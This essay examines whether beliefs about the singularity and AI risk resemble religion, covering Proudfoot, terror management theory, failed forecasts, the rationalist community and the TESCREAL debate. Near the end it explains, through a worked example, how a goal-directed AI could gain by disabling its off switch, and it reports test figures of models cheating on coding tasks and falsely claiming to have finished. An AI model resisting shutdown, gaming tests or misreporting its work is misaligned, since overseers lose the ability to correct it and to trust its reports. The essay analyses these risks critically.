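Critics who dismiss the forecasts as "religious" do not all mean the same thing by the word. For Horgan, it meant unscientific. Smith, in *The Materialists' Rapture*, an essay for the Christian magazine *First Things*, calls transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology) the world's newest religion. Smith recommends a religion, and complains that transhumanism offers the hopes of faith without a God to whom people owe thanks. The theologian Michael DeLashmutt's *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* similarly faults Kurzweil and Moravec for giving technology "ultimate significance", a place that Christians reserve for God. Both complaints depend on belief in God, so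 an atheist has no reason to accept them.

### Proudfoot on software immortals

In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, examines "techno-supernaturalism", the belief that godlike AI systems will bring people back to life as immortal software. Her examples come from Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. The chapter appeared in the same volume as the paper by Bringsjord and his co-authors.

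One parallel she draws is the promise of indescribable bliss. Bostrom once wrote an imaginary letter in which a posthuman says that human words for happiness cannot express what it feels. Believers have often talked about heaven the same way. Such a promise is hard to test, because a person who cannot say what an experience will be like has little basis for saying it will be good.

Proudfoot also objects to confident claims about what a superhuman mind would want. Tipler argued that a godlike intelligence at the end of time will love us and therefore give us immortality. Proudfoot calls this unjustified anthropomorphism. Theologians have long warned against deducing God's attitudes from human ones, and she thinks the same caution applies to posthumans.

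Proudfoot's main philosophical argument is about identity. Believers in uploading usually hold that a person is a pattern that can run on different hardware, like software. Suppose a computer runs two copies of a dead man. If each copy is the man, then by the ordinary logic of identity the two copies are one person. Yet they could hold different conversations at the same time. Proudfoot considers several ways out, including fuzzy logic, in which identity comes in degrees, and argues that each has problems. Kurzweil, who wants an AI to recreate his father from DNA, other people's memories and fifty boxes of papers, grants that one can argue the result would not be his father, but says it would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived.

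If Proudfoot is right about identity, uploading cannot give anyone eternal life. Machines could still become superintelligent, since surpassing humans doesn't require preserving anyone's identity.

The volume also printed a reply by Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist. He agrees that the technological afterlife closely parallels the religious one, but accuses Proudfoot of "analytic nitpicking" about identity. People's atoms, knowledge and personality all change over a lifetime, he says, so strict logical identity is the wrong test. He argues that continuity makes him the same man he was forty years ago. A simulation made decades after someone's death would break that continuity and would lack the person's body and surroundings. Gradually replacing body parts with electronics might preserve it, so Heylighen thinks some kind of technological immortality is possible in principle.

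### Terror management theory

Proudfoot explains the appeal of techno-supernaturalism with terror management theory, which social psychologists based on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to In-Mind's *Death and deities*, the theory holds that humans know they will die, and that this knowledge would cause crippling anxiety if they couldn't manage it, so they seek immortality. They may seek it literally, through an afterlife, or symbolically, by contributing to a culture that will outlast them. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) argue in *Faith and Finitude* that religion has lasted largely because it promises literal immortality.

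*Faith and the Fear of Death* (Jong, 2018) describes a 1989 experiment in which 22 American judges set bail for a hypothetical woman charged with prostitution. Half of them, chosen at random, first had to imagine and write about their own death. Those judges set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. According to terror management theory, this happened because thoughts of death make people defend their culture's values. But the evidence for the theory is mixed. In 2022 Many Labs 4, a project to repeat experiments in many laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard effects. The bail experiment also measured punishment, so it provides little direct evidence about why people believe in an afterlife, including a digital one.

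Kurzweil's life fits the theory well. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and he says this loss first drew him to the possibilities of future technology. Heylighen finds the theory plausible but doubts it is necessary. He thinks people simply took the idea from religion, since even a convinced atheist grows up hearing about an afterlife and may be tempted to reinterpret it scientifically.

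### The debunking argument

Proudfoot's explanation becomes a debunking argument when someone adds the missing steps:

1. People expect the singularity because the expectation relieves their fear of death.
2. Fear of death would make them expect it whether or not it was coming.
3. If the cause of a belief would produce it whether or not it was true, the belief is unjustified unless the believer has independent evidence.
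4. Believers in the singularity have no independent evidence.
5. So their belief is unjustified.

Kurzweil's own account gives some support to the claim that fear of death causes belief in the singularity. But terror management theory applies to everyone, and most people who fear death do not expect a singularity, so fear alone cannot explain who believes. Heylighen's cultural explanation cannot explain this either, because sceptics also grew up hearing about the afterlife. Moreover, a motive can explain why someone studies a question without explaining the answer they reach. A woman may become a cancer researcher because her mother died of cancer, and nobody treats this as a flaw in her results.

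Premise 2 is about how firmly people hold their belief in the singularity. It applies to someone who would keep expecting the singularity whatever happened, but not to Vinge, who described in advance what the world would look like if he was wrong.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is not about motives. To defend it, a critic has to use evidence about computing, brains and the difficulty of research to show that the arguments of Good and Chalmers fail. That would already show that the belief is unjustified, so attributing it to the fear of death would add little. Nor does the attribution help a critic who can't show this, because the believers then have evidence whatever their motives are.

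The conclusion also leaves open whether the singularity is coming. Proudfoot acknowledges in a note that her psychological explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, just as it does not falsify the claims of supernatural religion.

### Whether comfort can explain a forecast of extinction

Fear of death is an odd explanation for the belief that AI will kill everyone. Extinction would rule out literal immortality for anyone who hoped to live on in a machine. It would also rule out symbolic immortality, because nobody would be left to remember the dead.

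Geraci makes a similar distinction in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from a later book. There, Hollywood's disaster films are "eschatological" because they show the end of the world, but they are apocalyptic only if a better world follows. A forecast of extinction with nothing afterwards therefore lacks the better world that makes an apocalypse comforting.

Some scholars reply that religious prophecy includes terror too. In both AI narratives and many religious ones, upheaval comes before the new Eden, according to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. This comparison fits people who expect either paradise or extinction, depending on whether someone solves alignment in time, but not people who think extinction is the most likely outcome.

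The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both existential hope and existential fear, and Geraci and Robinson summarise her as claiming that anxiety lies at the root of both. Her example of hope is a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where fifty or sixty people, mostly young men, discussed how technology might end suffering. The organisers were looking for one rule to guide all ethical decisions. When Singler suggested that this sounded rather like religious talk of a deity as the basis of morality, they strongly denied it.

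Her example of despair is an episode on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped create it. It might even punish simulated copies of those who had died. The idea became known as Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature whose gaze is fatal. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Some members compared the Basilisk to the God they had learned about in Sunday school, or to Pascal's Wager.

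The Basilisk episode is good evidence that people with no religion can build something much like a doctrine of hell. In a 2016 survey, 84% of LessWrong respondents held no religious views, though only 30% said they came from families without religion. The episode is weaker evidence about why people expect AI to be dangerous, because the Basilisk was one member's thought experiment, and Yudkowsky wrote when he banned it that he hoped the argument was false.

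Singler suggests that even despair can reassure people, because it makes them feel they know where AI is heading. This may be true of some people, but if hope and despair both comfort, comfort cannot explain why a person holds one forecast rather than the other. The explanation would also apply equally to all believers, regardless of how much evidence they have.

Denial can be comforting too. Becker recounts how, in early 2020, he saw a graph predicting that the United States would have hundreds of thousands of COVID-19 cases by the end of March. Alarmed, he looked for errors and found no obvious ones, but the prediction still seemed too unlikely to him. It came true. Under terror management theory, we would expect people to react the same way to a warning that AI might kill everyone. People can also have financial motives for their beliefs. A shareholder in an AI company gains from believing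 that its products are safe, and may also gain from believing that they will soon be superhuman. Since the sceptic, the shareholder and the prophet all have motives for their beliefs, we can only choose between those beliefs by looking at the evidence.

### What the likeness is good for

The likeness does give a reason to check for motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting weak arguments for a conclusion one wants. Kurzweil's best-known chart, for example, plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer and shows them arriving ever faster, which he takes as evidence of a general law of accelerating progress. Becker found that the biological milestones mostly lead up to humans, as if humans were the goal of evolution. The technological ones omit gunpowder, Newtonian physics, germ theory and the railway, none of which fits the curve. People also remember recent centuries in more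 detail than distant ones, so a list of memorable events will seem to accelerate even if progress did not. This criticism doesn't depend on Kurzweil's interest in immortality, though that interest is a reason to look for such errors.

Dates are easier to check than motives. Several prominent ones have now passed:

| Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1962: a computer able to design a better one, probably by 1978 | Did not happen by then |
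| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer will beat a human at chess by 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and, by default, wipe out humanity | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky's institute, 2001: its own AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil, 2005: medicine will overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing in the 2010s | Did not happen |
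| Kurzweil, 2005: effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil, 2009: technology will be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024 | Did not happen |

Kurzweil's forecasts about disease and the brain come from the answers he published to accompany *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%, though some independent estimates are much lower. His successes are mostly in computing and electronics, though he also predicted in 1999 that military drones would be commonplace by 2009. His clearest failures concern health and long life, where he has the strongest personal reason to be optimistic, and his predicted date for these advances has moved. In 2024 he said that by 2029 medical progress would give diligent people back a full year of life for every year that passed. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern.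 It would also follow from Kelly's objection to "thinkism", since experiments on living bodies are slow however fast computers become.

Kurzweil has not moved his 2029 date for human-level AI. But he expected engineers to reach it largely by learning how the brain works, and the leading systems of 2026 came mainly from training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. If his date proves right, it will be partly for reasons he did not give.

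Yudkowsky's early forecasts are harder to attribute to a desire for comfort. In 1999 he expected a catastrophe, and in 2001 his institute expected to build a superhuman AI itself, which he hoped at the time would be friendly. The predicted dates were too early in both cases, and overconfidence about the speed of technology explains this better than a wish for immortality does.

A missed date should reduce confidence in the event as well as in its timing. Suppose that in 2001 someone gave superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2020, a 10% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. Once 2020 has passed without it, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the chance that it will ever arrive has fallen from 90% to 50%. Someone who moves the date to 2040 and stays 90% confident has ignored the failure, unless new evidence has appeared. The progress of language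 models since 2020 is such evidence and could justify raising the estimate again. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher who expected Christ to return by 1844, had no comparable evidence when they set new dates.

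## Whether the movement behaves like a religion

Besides sharing a forecast, Miller's followers held camp meetings and printed newspapers, and after the forecast failed in 1844, some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Critics who call the singularity movement a church or a sect are referring to this side of religion, how members behave together. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of religion, which scholars have never agreed on.

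### Defining religion by content and by function

Some scholars define religion by its content. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor called it "belief in spiritual beings". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, later scholars added impersonal powers such as karma and the Dao, so the definition also covered forms of Buddhism that have no gods. Kevin Schilbrack, a philosopher of religion, proposed the word "superempirical" for things like gods and the Dao, which are neither empirical nor produced by anything empirical.

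A critic who defines religion by belief in superempirical beings or powers has to find members of the movement who hold such a belief. Belief in a coming superintelligence doesn't qualify, because engineers would build it and it would run on physical chips.

Other scholars define religion by what it does. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined it as any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich defined it as whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. Applying these definitions to the singularity movement requires evidence of whether shared practices bind its members together, and whether one concern decides what work they do and where their money goes. Scholars have used functional definitions like these to classify Marxism, nationalism and even celebrity fandom as religions, so showing that the singularity movement also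 qualifies does not by itself show that anything is wrong with it.

A third approach lists typical traits of religions and requires a minimum number of them. The encyclopedia's example has five traits: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits members expect from taking part, and a sense of being a distinct community. A group with three of these is a borderline religion, and a group with two is at most a "quasi-religion". A stricter version requires the first trait.

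### A church for an artificial god

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, did set out to found an AI religion. In 2015 he filed papers for a nonprofit called Way of the Future. The University of Chicago Divinity School quotes the nonprofit's aim, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society through worship of it. WIRED made the filing public in 2017. Levandowski told the magazine that the coming AI would not be a god that makes lightning, but asked what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

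The church did very little. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the church never opened its doors. Its funds had stayed at $175,172 since 2017, and Levandowski gave the money to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. He dissolved the church at the end of 2020, according to the records used in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), and the closure became public in February 2021.

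In November 2023 he announced that he was reopening it and that, by his own count, a couple of thousand people had joined him. CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023) reports a milder purpose this time, which is to help people understand AI and give more of them a say in its use.

Way of the Future therefore fits neither definition well. Its god would have been a machine, and its bank balance did not change for three years, so it probably did little to unite people. It is good evidence that one wealthy engineer wanted to worship AI, but we can infer little from it about the thousands of people who work on AI and did not join.

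### Ritual inside the companies

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, describes behavior at the company that resembles ritual in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). At a company retreat, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing an AGI that had seemed aligned but turned out to be deceitful. He said that OpenAI would have a duty to destroy such a system. Sutskever also led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI". One researcher told Hao that some colleagues, including Sutskever, believed AGI would bring about a literal rapture.

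The researcher's remark is second-hand evidence of what Sutskever believed. The bonfire shows that he took the danger seriously and liked theatrical gestures, but the people around it were not worshipping the effigy. Durkheim's definition fits better, since such events are meant to unite a group around a purpose. They did not unite this group very firmly, since in November 2023 Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman, and nearly all the staff sided with Altman.

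Religious language is also common among people who want AI to develop faster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" includes a list of patron saints. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published by *The Economist*, Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto. The first saint on the list is the online persona of a founder of "effective accelerationism", who describes that movement as a "meta-religion". Some of this is plainly a joke, so critics who cite it as evidence of worship have to show that the speakers mean it.

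### The rationalist community and the Zizians

The rationalist community formed around *The Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts on how to think better. (It is unrelated to the view that Bringsjord and his co-authors called rationalism.) Its members meet on LessWrong and at a conference centre called Lighthaven, and some live in group houses in the San Francisco Bay Area. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible and has helped fund work on AI risk.

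Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with its more troubled groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan writes that *The Sequences* implicitly promise that readers can learn an art of thinking, solve all their problems and join the small elite that shapes humanity's future. The promise is false, in Brennan's view, and some of the people it attracts want an authority who will perfect them and assign them a role. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in being that authority and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

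One interviewee, Mike Blume, was depressed and unemployed when he arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the "lightcone", the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. This is what Tillich meant by a dominant concern. The concern also helped Blume, who recovered and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

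The community has three of the five listed traits: ethical norms, expected benefits and a strong sense of being distinct. It lacks the other two, shared worship and shared belief in superempirical beings. Like a political party with an ambitious programme, it would therefore count as a borderline religion under the loose version of the test and not as a religion under the strict version.

A few small groups within or near the community, perhaps half a dozen by Brennan's count, went much further. At Leverage Research, an organisation that was trying to build a complete theory of psychology, researchers first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another. Many came to believe that the occult really worked, and hostile factions fought each other with occult rituals. Leverage is the closest match to a religion in or near the movement, because it had both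 a belief in unseen powers and rites directed at them. But the belief in demons grew out of the organisation's work on psychology and had little to do with forecasts about AI.

The Zizians, the best known and most violent of these groups, are a loose collection of vegan anarchist transhumanists named after a blogger called Ziz. Reports link them to six violent deaths. Brennan blames the violence on an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, according to which they should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of killing a witness against the group seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

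The journalist Ian Leslie writes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, but he agrees with Brennan that the case is not a complete anomaly. Nobody has compared the number of such groups with the number in other movements of similar size and age. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan sought out people from groups that had gone wrong, so the ten interviews can show how this happens but not how often, and they provide no evidence about researchers who have never lived in a group house.

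### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader claim about the people who want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the effort. The acronym takes their initials:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with much longer lives.
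- Extropianism: people should settle space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman mind.
- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: the community around Yudkowsky.
- Effective altruism: the movement to do the most good.
- Longtermism: effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

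These definitions come from Brennan, a critic of the thesis. Gebru and Torres claim that the seven share members, funders and origins. The biologist Julian Huxley, who did most to popularise the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic attitudes survive in the movement's interest in IQ and its neglect of people AI already harms. They also see its promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse as closely linked, because a technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity. Torres, a former longtermist, has called the bundle a new secular religion.

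If all the links are real, they would explain why certain assumptions go unquestioned in Silicon Valley, such as the idea that intelligence is one measurable quantity. They would also be a reason to check whose interests the movement's priorities serve. But they would not show that AGI is impossible, or that it would be safe. Similarly, statisticians still use the correlation coefficient even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed it, were eugenicists.

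Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety, rather than attempt an all-purpose system. This is a sensible engineering argument, and it doesn't depend on anything Huxley said or did.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, accept the thesis and look for its effects in published research. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

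Part of this gap comes from the method. The models had to put each paper into exactly one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while that of safety did not. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. The count still shows that safety researchers seldom even mention race. Eugenic roots might explain this, but so might an ordinary division of labour between two fields.

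Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI have blood on their hands. A person can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and an effective altruist may spend a career on malaria. Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

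Brennan grants that the label has some use. Republicans and Democrats disagree about nearly everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want elections. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But Brennan objects to blaming people for what others who share their assumptions do, such as blaming effective altruists in general for the fraud committed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which they condemned. Despite accusing the movement, Torres wants much the same policy as Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist among the accused, and supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

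### AI safety as an epistemic community

Some scholars instead describe the same people as an epistemic community, a political science term for a network of experts with recognised competence and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the idea to AI researchers who campaign on military uses of AI, and compared them with the experts who had worked on limiting anti-ballistic missiles.

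Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, use a looser definition: a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four ways the AI safety community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from the same network, join an AI company and then read safety papers on the network's forums. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of these activities. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued.

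This description explains more than "religion" does because it identifies the channels through which a belief spreads and who funds them. It is also fairer, since climate scientists form an epistemic community too, and belonging to one implies nothing about whether its members are right. But it raises a worry about uniformity. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that scholars have criticised AI safety for ideological homogeneity and for excluding outsiders, and that the field has since broadened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

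### Whom the recent critics accuse

Since 2023 the charge has come from several directions. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is mainly about the optimists and the billionaires who fund them. In *The Singularity Cult*, a sympathetic account of the book, Horgan (2025) says that effective altruism lets such men present greed as concern for trillions of future people. Horgan spoke at the movement's Singularity Summit in 2008 and thought the cult was funny. Now it scares him, partly because ChatGPT took him by surprise. The objections he presses hardest concern pollution, lost jobs, surveillance and arms races, which would be just as serious if nobody in the industry had ever behaved like a cultist.

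Others level the charge at both camps. Hao describes the "Boomers" and "Doomers" as factions that share a belief in AGI's enormous power. Her main comparison, though, is with colonial empires that took land and labour in the name of progress. Farrell sees two sects, one that worships progress and another that is terrified of godlike machines.

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, traces the resemblance to the fear of death. He anticipates the objection that no sane person equates technology with traditional religion, and answers with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist. Cannon told Epstein that he sees the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Cannon does meet a definition of religion based on what people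 believe, but his belief in God comes from an existing church rather than from the singularity movement.

The investor Peter Thiel attacked the pessimists in four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. He argued that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would today win power by promising to protect people from catastrophe. According to recordings that newspapers obtained, he gave Yudkowsky, whose institute he had earlier helped to fund, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure. Thiel's argument relies on scripture more openly than anything Yudkowsky has written about AI. Without the scripture, it is the ordinary political worry that frightened people accept tyrants.

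Religious bodies have mostly treated the worship of machines and the dangers of machines as separate issues. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. It also warns that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival. Pope Leo XIV addressed the risks of AI in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. Secular critics could also condemn the worship of machines while taking warnings about them seriously, as the Vatican does.

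### From "sect" to "false"

Most people who call the movement a sect want their readers to conclude that its claims are false. That conclusion needs another premise, for example that the distinctive claims of sects are usually false. This may well be true, and if it is, learning that a claim comes from a sect should make us think it less likely if we know nothing else about it. Once we have independent evidence, we should judge the claim by that evidence. The Pythagoreans, for example, were a closed brotherhood, but their mathematics was sound.

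The inference also fails when critics use it against both camps. If superhuman AI arrives, it will either destroy humanity or not, so the optimists and the pessimists cannot both be wrong about survival, however much each camp resembles a sect.

The claim that machines might escape human control also began outside the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. Turing had said something similar in 1951, and both warnings came decades before *The Sequences*.

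Cultishness may accompany originality. *The cult deficit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an argument that every truly innovative project has cultish elements. The argument draws on Thiel's writing in praise of groups that believe they know a secret. Most secrets of that kind are probably worthless, so an observer has to examine a cultish group's ideas to find out whether its members are cranks or pioneers.

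The weaker conclusion that closed groups are bad at correcting their errors still holds. People judge whether a belief is reasonable partly by checking with the people around them. As Brennan puts it, anyone who wants to convince a person of nonsense can introduce them to four believers and keep them away from critics. At Leverage, colleagues lived together and dated each other. Research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not check the others. Groups with an outside task, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more functional because they could see if they were failing at it.

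Agreement can be much weaker evidence for a forecast when people follow one another than when they judge independently. Suppose each of ten people is three times as likely to endorse a true forecast as a false one. If they judge independently and all endorse it, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. If nine of them simply follow the first, the odds are multiplied by only 3.

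How far this applies to AI safety depends on how closed the field is. Researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. But most of AI safety's arguments are on public forums where anyone can criticise them, and some of its best-known allies came from elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spent decades in university research before he began to warn about superhuman AI, so his agreement counts for more than that of another long-standing LessWrong member.

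*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to leave the community. Researchers would publish their data and methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without first earning the group's trust. This would be harder for companies than for forum members, because much of what a frontier developer knows about its own models is a trade secret.

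## Whether expecting a human-friendly superintelligence is an act of faith

People who expect a superintelligence to be good for humans have different reasons. Some think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be benevolent without being designed that way. Others think that engineers can make it benevolent. Refuting the first belief would not refute the second, and even if the engineers failed, the machine might still turn out benevolent by luck.

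### Benevolence by default

The belief that a superintelligence will be benevolent without being designed that way usually relies on an argument about moral insight. Intelligent beings discover truths, including truths about right and wrong, so a being far more intelligent than humans would know better than they do how to act, and would act accordingly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, lists this argument as "Superintelligence is Benevolence". According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Friendly artificial intelligence*, some philosophers claim that any truly rational agent will naturally be benevolent, so deliberate safeguards could be unnecessary or even harmful.

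The usual reply is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at working out what is true and which actions lead to which results. A chess program searches for the moves that score best, and if a programmer reverses the scoring, it will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Similarly, someone who understands viruses perfectly can use that knowledge to stop or start a plague.

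Whether the thesis holds for every possible mind depends on an old dispute in moral philosophy. David Hume held that reason only tells people how to get what they already want, while Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would act morally. But even if Kant was right, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without being rational in his sense. And even a morally perfect machine might replace people with happier beings that use fewer resources, if the right thing to do is to maximise total happiness.

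A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. Most possible arrangements of car parts would not drive, but car makers don't choose arrangements at random. AI developers don't choose minds at random either, since they select the training data and decide which behaviour to reward. The thesis therefore refutes the claim that benevolence is inevitable, but doesn't show how likely it is.

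### Resources and shutdown

A second argument, from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, holds that benevolence is unlikely unless someone works to bring it about. According to the summary in Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), extra resources help with nearly any goal, and a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. Most goals therefore give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a system could be dangerous merely by being indifferent to human survival.

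Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a calculation, which it values at 1, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Disabling the switch raises its chance of finishing from 90% to 100%, a gain of 0.1 in expected value. The result is the same whether the goal is to cure malaria or to count grains of sand. This answers another objection on Yampolskiy's list, that a drive for self-preservation would have to be programmed in, because the system in the example has no such drive, only a goal and the ability to plan.

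The example also shows how the argument can fail. If the system loses more than 0.1 by disobeying its operators, it will leave the switch alone. Designers would have to make sure that training gives the system this preference. The argument also assumes that the system pursues some result in the world. A program that answers one question and stops would gain little from money or from running longer. But developers now train models to work on a task for long periods, because long tasks are valuable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that this persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

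"Most goals" here means most of the goals a system could have, and training may produce only a few of those. The argument is a good reason to check for power seeking, but we can't use it to predict how often we will find it.

### Learning values from people

Another reason to expect benevolence by default is that AI systems learn from humans. Writers on friendly AI used to worry that human values were too complex to write down as a program. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to satisfy as many preferences as possible, which might alter people's brains to make them want only things that are easy to provide.

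Language models have made this worry less pressing because they learn about human values from an enormous amount of text, so nobody has to write those values down for them. They can also explain why altering people's brains is not what anyone meant. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, just as a successful swindler understands his victims well. The text also includes plenty of lies and cruelty, and later training rewards models for completing tasks, which can teach them to satisfy whichever person or program grades them.

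In the developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites both figures. These models had learned from human writing and were still often dishonest under pressure. Confidence that a superintelligence will be friendly without special effort therefore goes well beyond the evidence, and of all the beliefs about friendly AI, it comes closest to faith.

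### The demand for a guarantee

Early critics of the engineering approach mostly attacked the idea of a guarantee. In *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of *The New Atlantis*, argued that programmers would have to "solve all of ethics" before they could guarantee ethical behaviour in robots. They used a definition from Yudkowsky, in which a friendly machine does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of personal environment, and tries to prevent these harms when it sees them.

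Keiper and Schulman then imagined a robot babysitter and a child who asks for ice cream. Sugar and fat carry health risks, but so does a diet with too little fat, and the child may be very sad if the robot refuses. If he starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. In a harder case, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and can stop him only by shooting him first. Either choice breaks the definition. The right answer may also change if the gunman is a police officer. They argued that better predictions would not settle such cases, because people disagree about how to value the outcomes.

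Keiper and Schulman were right that no list of forbidden harms can resolve a conflict between the items on it. This refutes a promise of moral perfection, but not a promise of acceptable safety. Parents hire babysitters who have not solved ethics, because they want someone who will avoid disasters, ask when in doubt and accept correction. A machine that met this standard would make some decisions that reasonable people would dispute, which is far less serious than extinction.

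Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that developers can promise even this much. He observes that ordinary software is so insecure that its makers have customers waive any guarantee, and he thinks it may be impossible, even in principle, to make complex software safe enough. Elsewhere he argues that people cannot predict the particular decisions of a system more intelligent than they are, and so cannot check them in advance. He also points out that somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose, which no safe design would prevent.

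A system can be safe even if its decisions are unpredictable. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmer can be certain that it will never make an illegal one. Turing's proof rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about programs they design for that purpose. Large neural networks are not designed that way, and nobody knows how to state "does not harm people" as precisely as the rules of chess. Yampolskiy's case against a guarantee is therefore strong for the systems that companies now build, but it doesn't show that those systems will probably cause a disaster.

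### Goertzel's reply to the Singularity Institute

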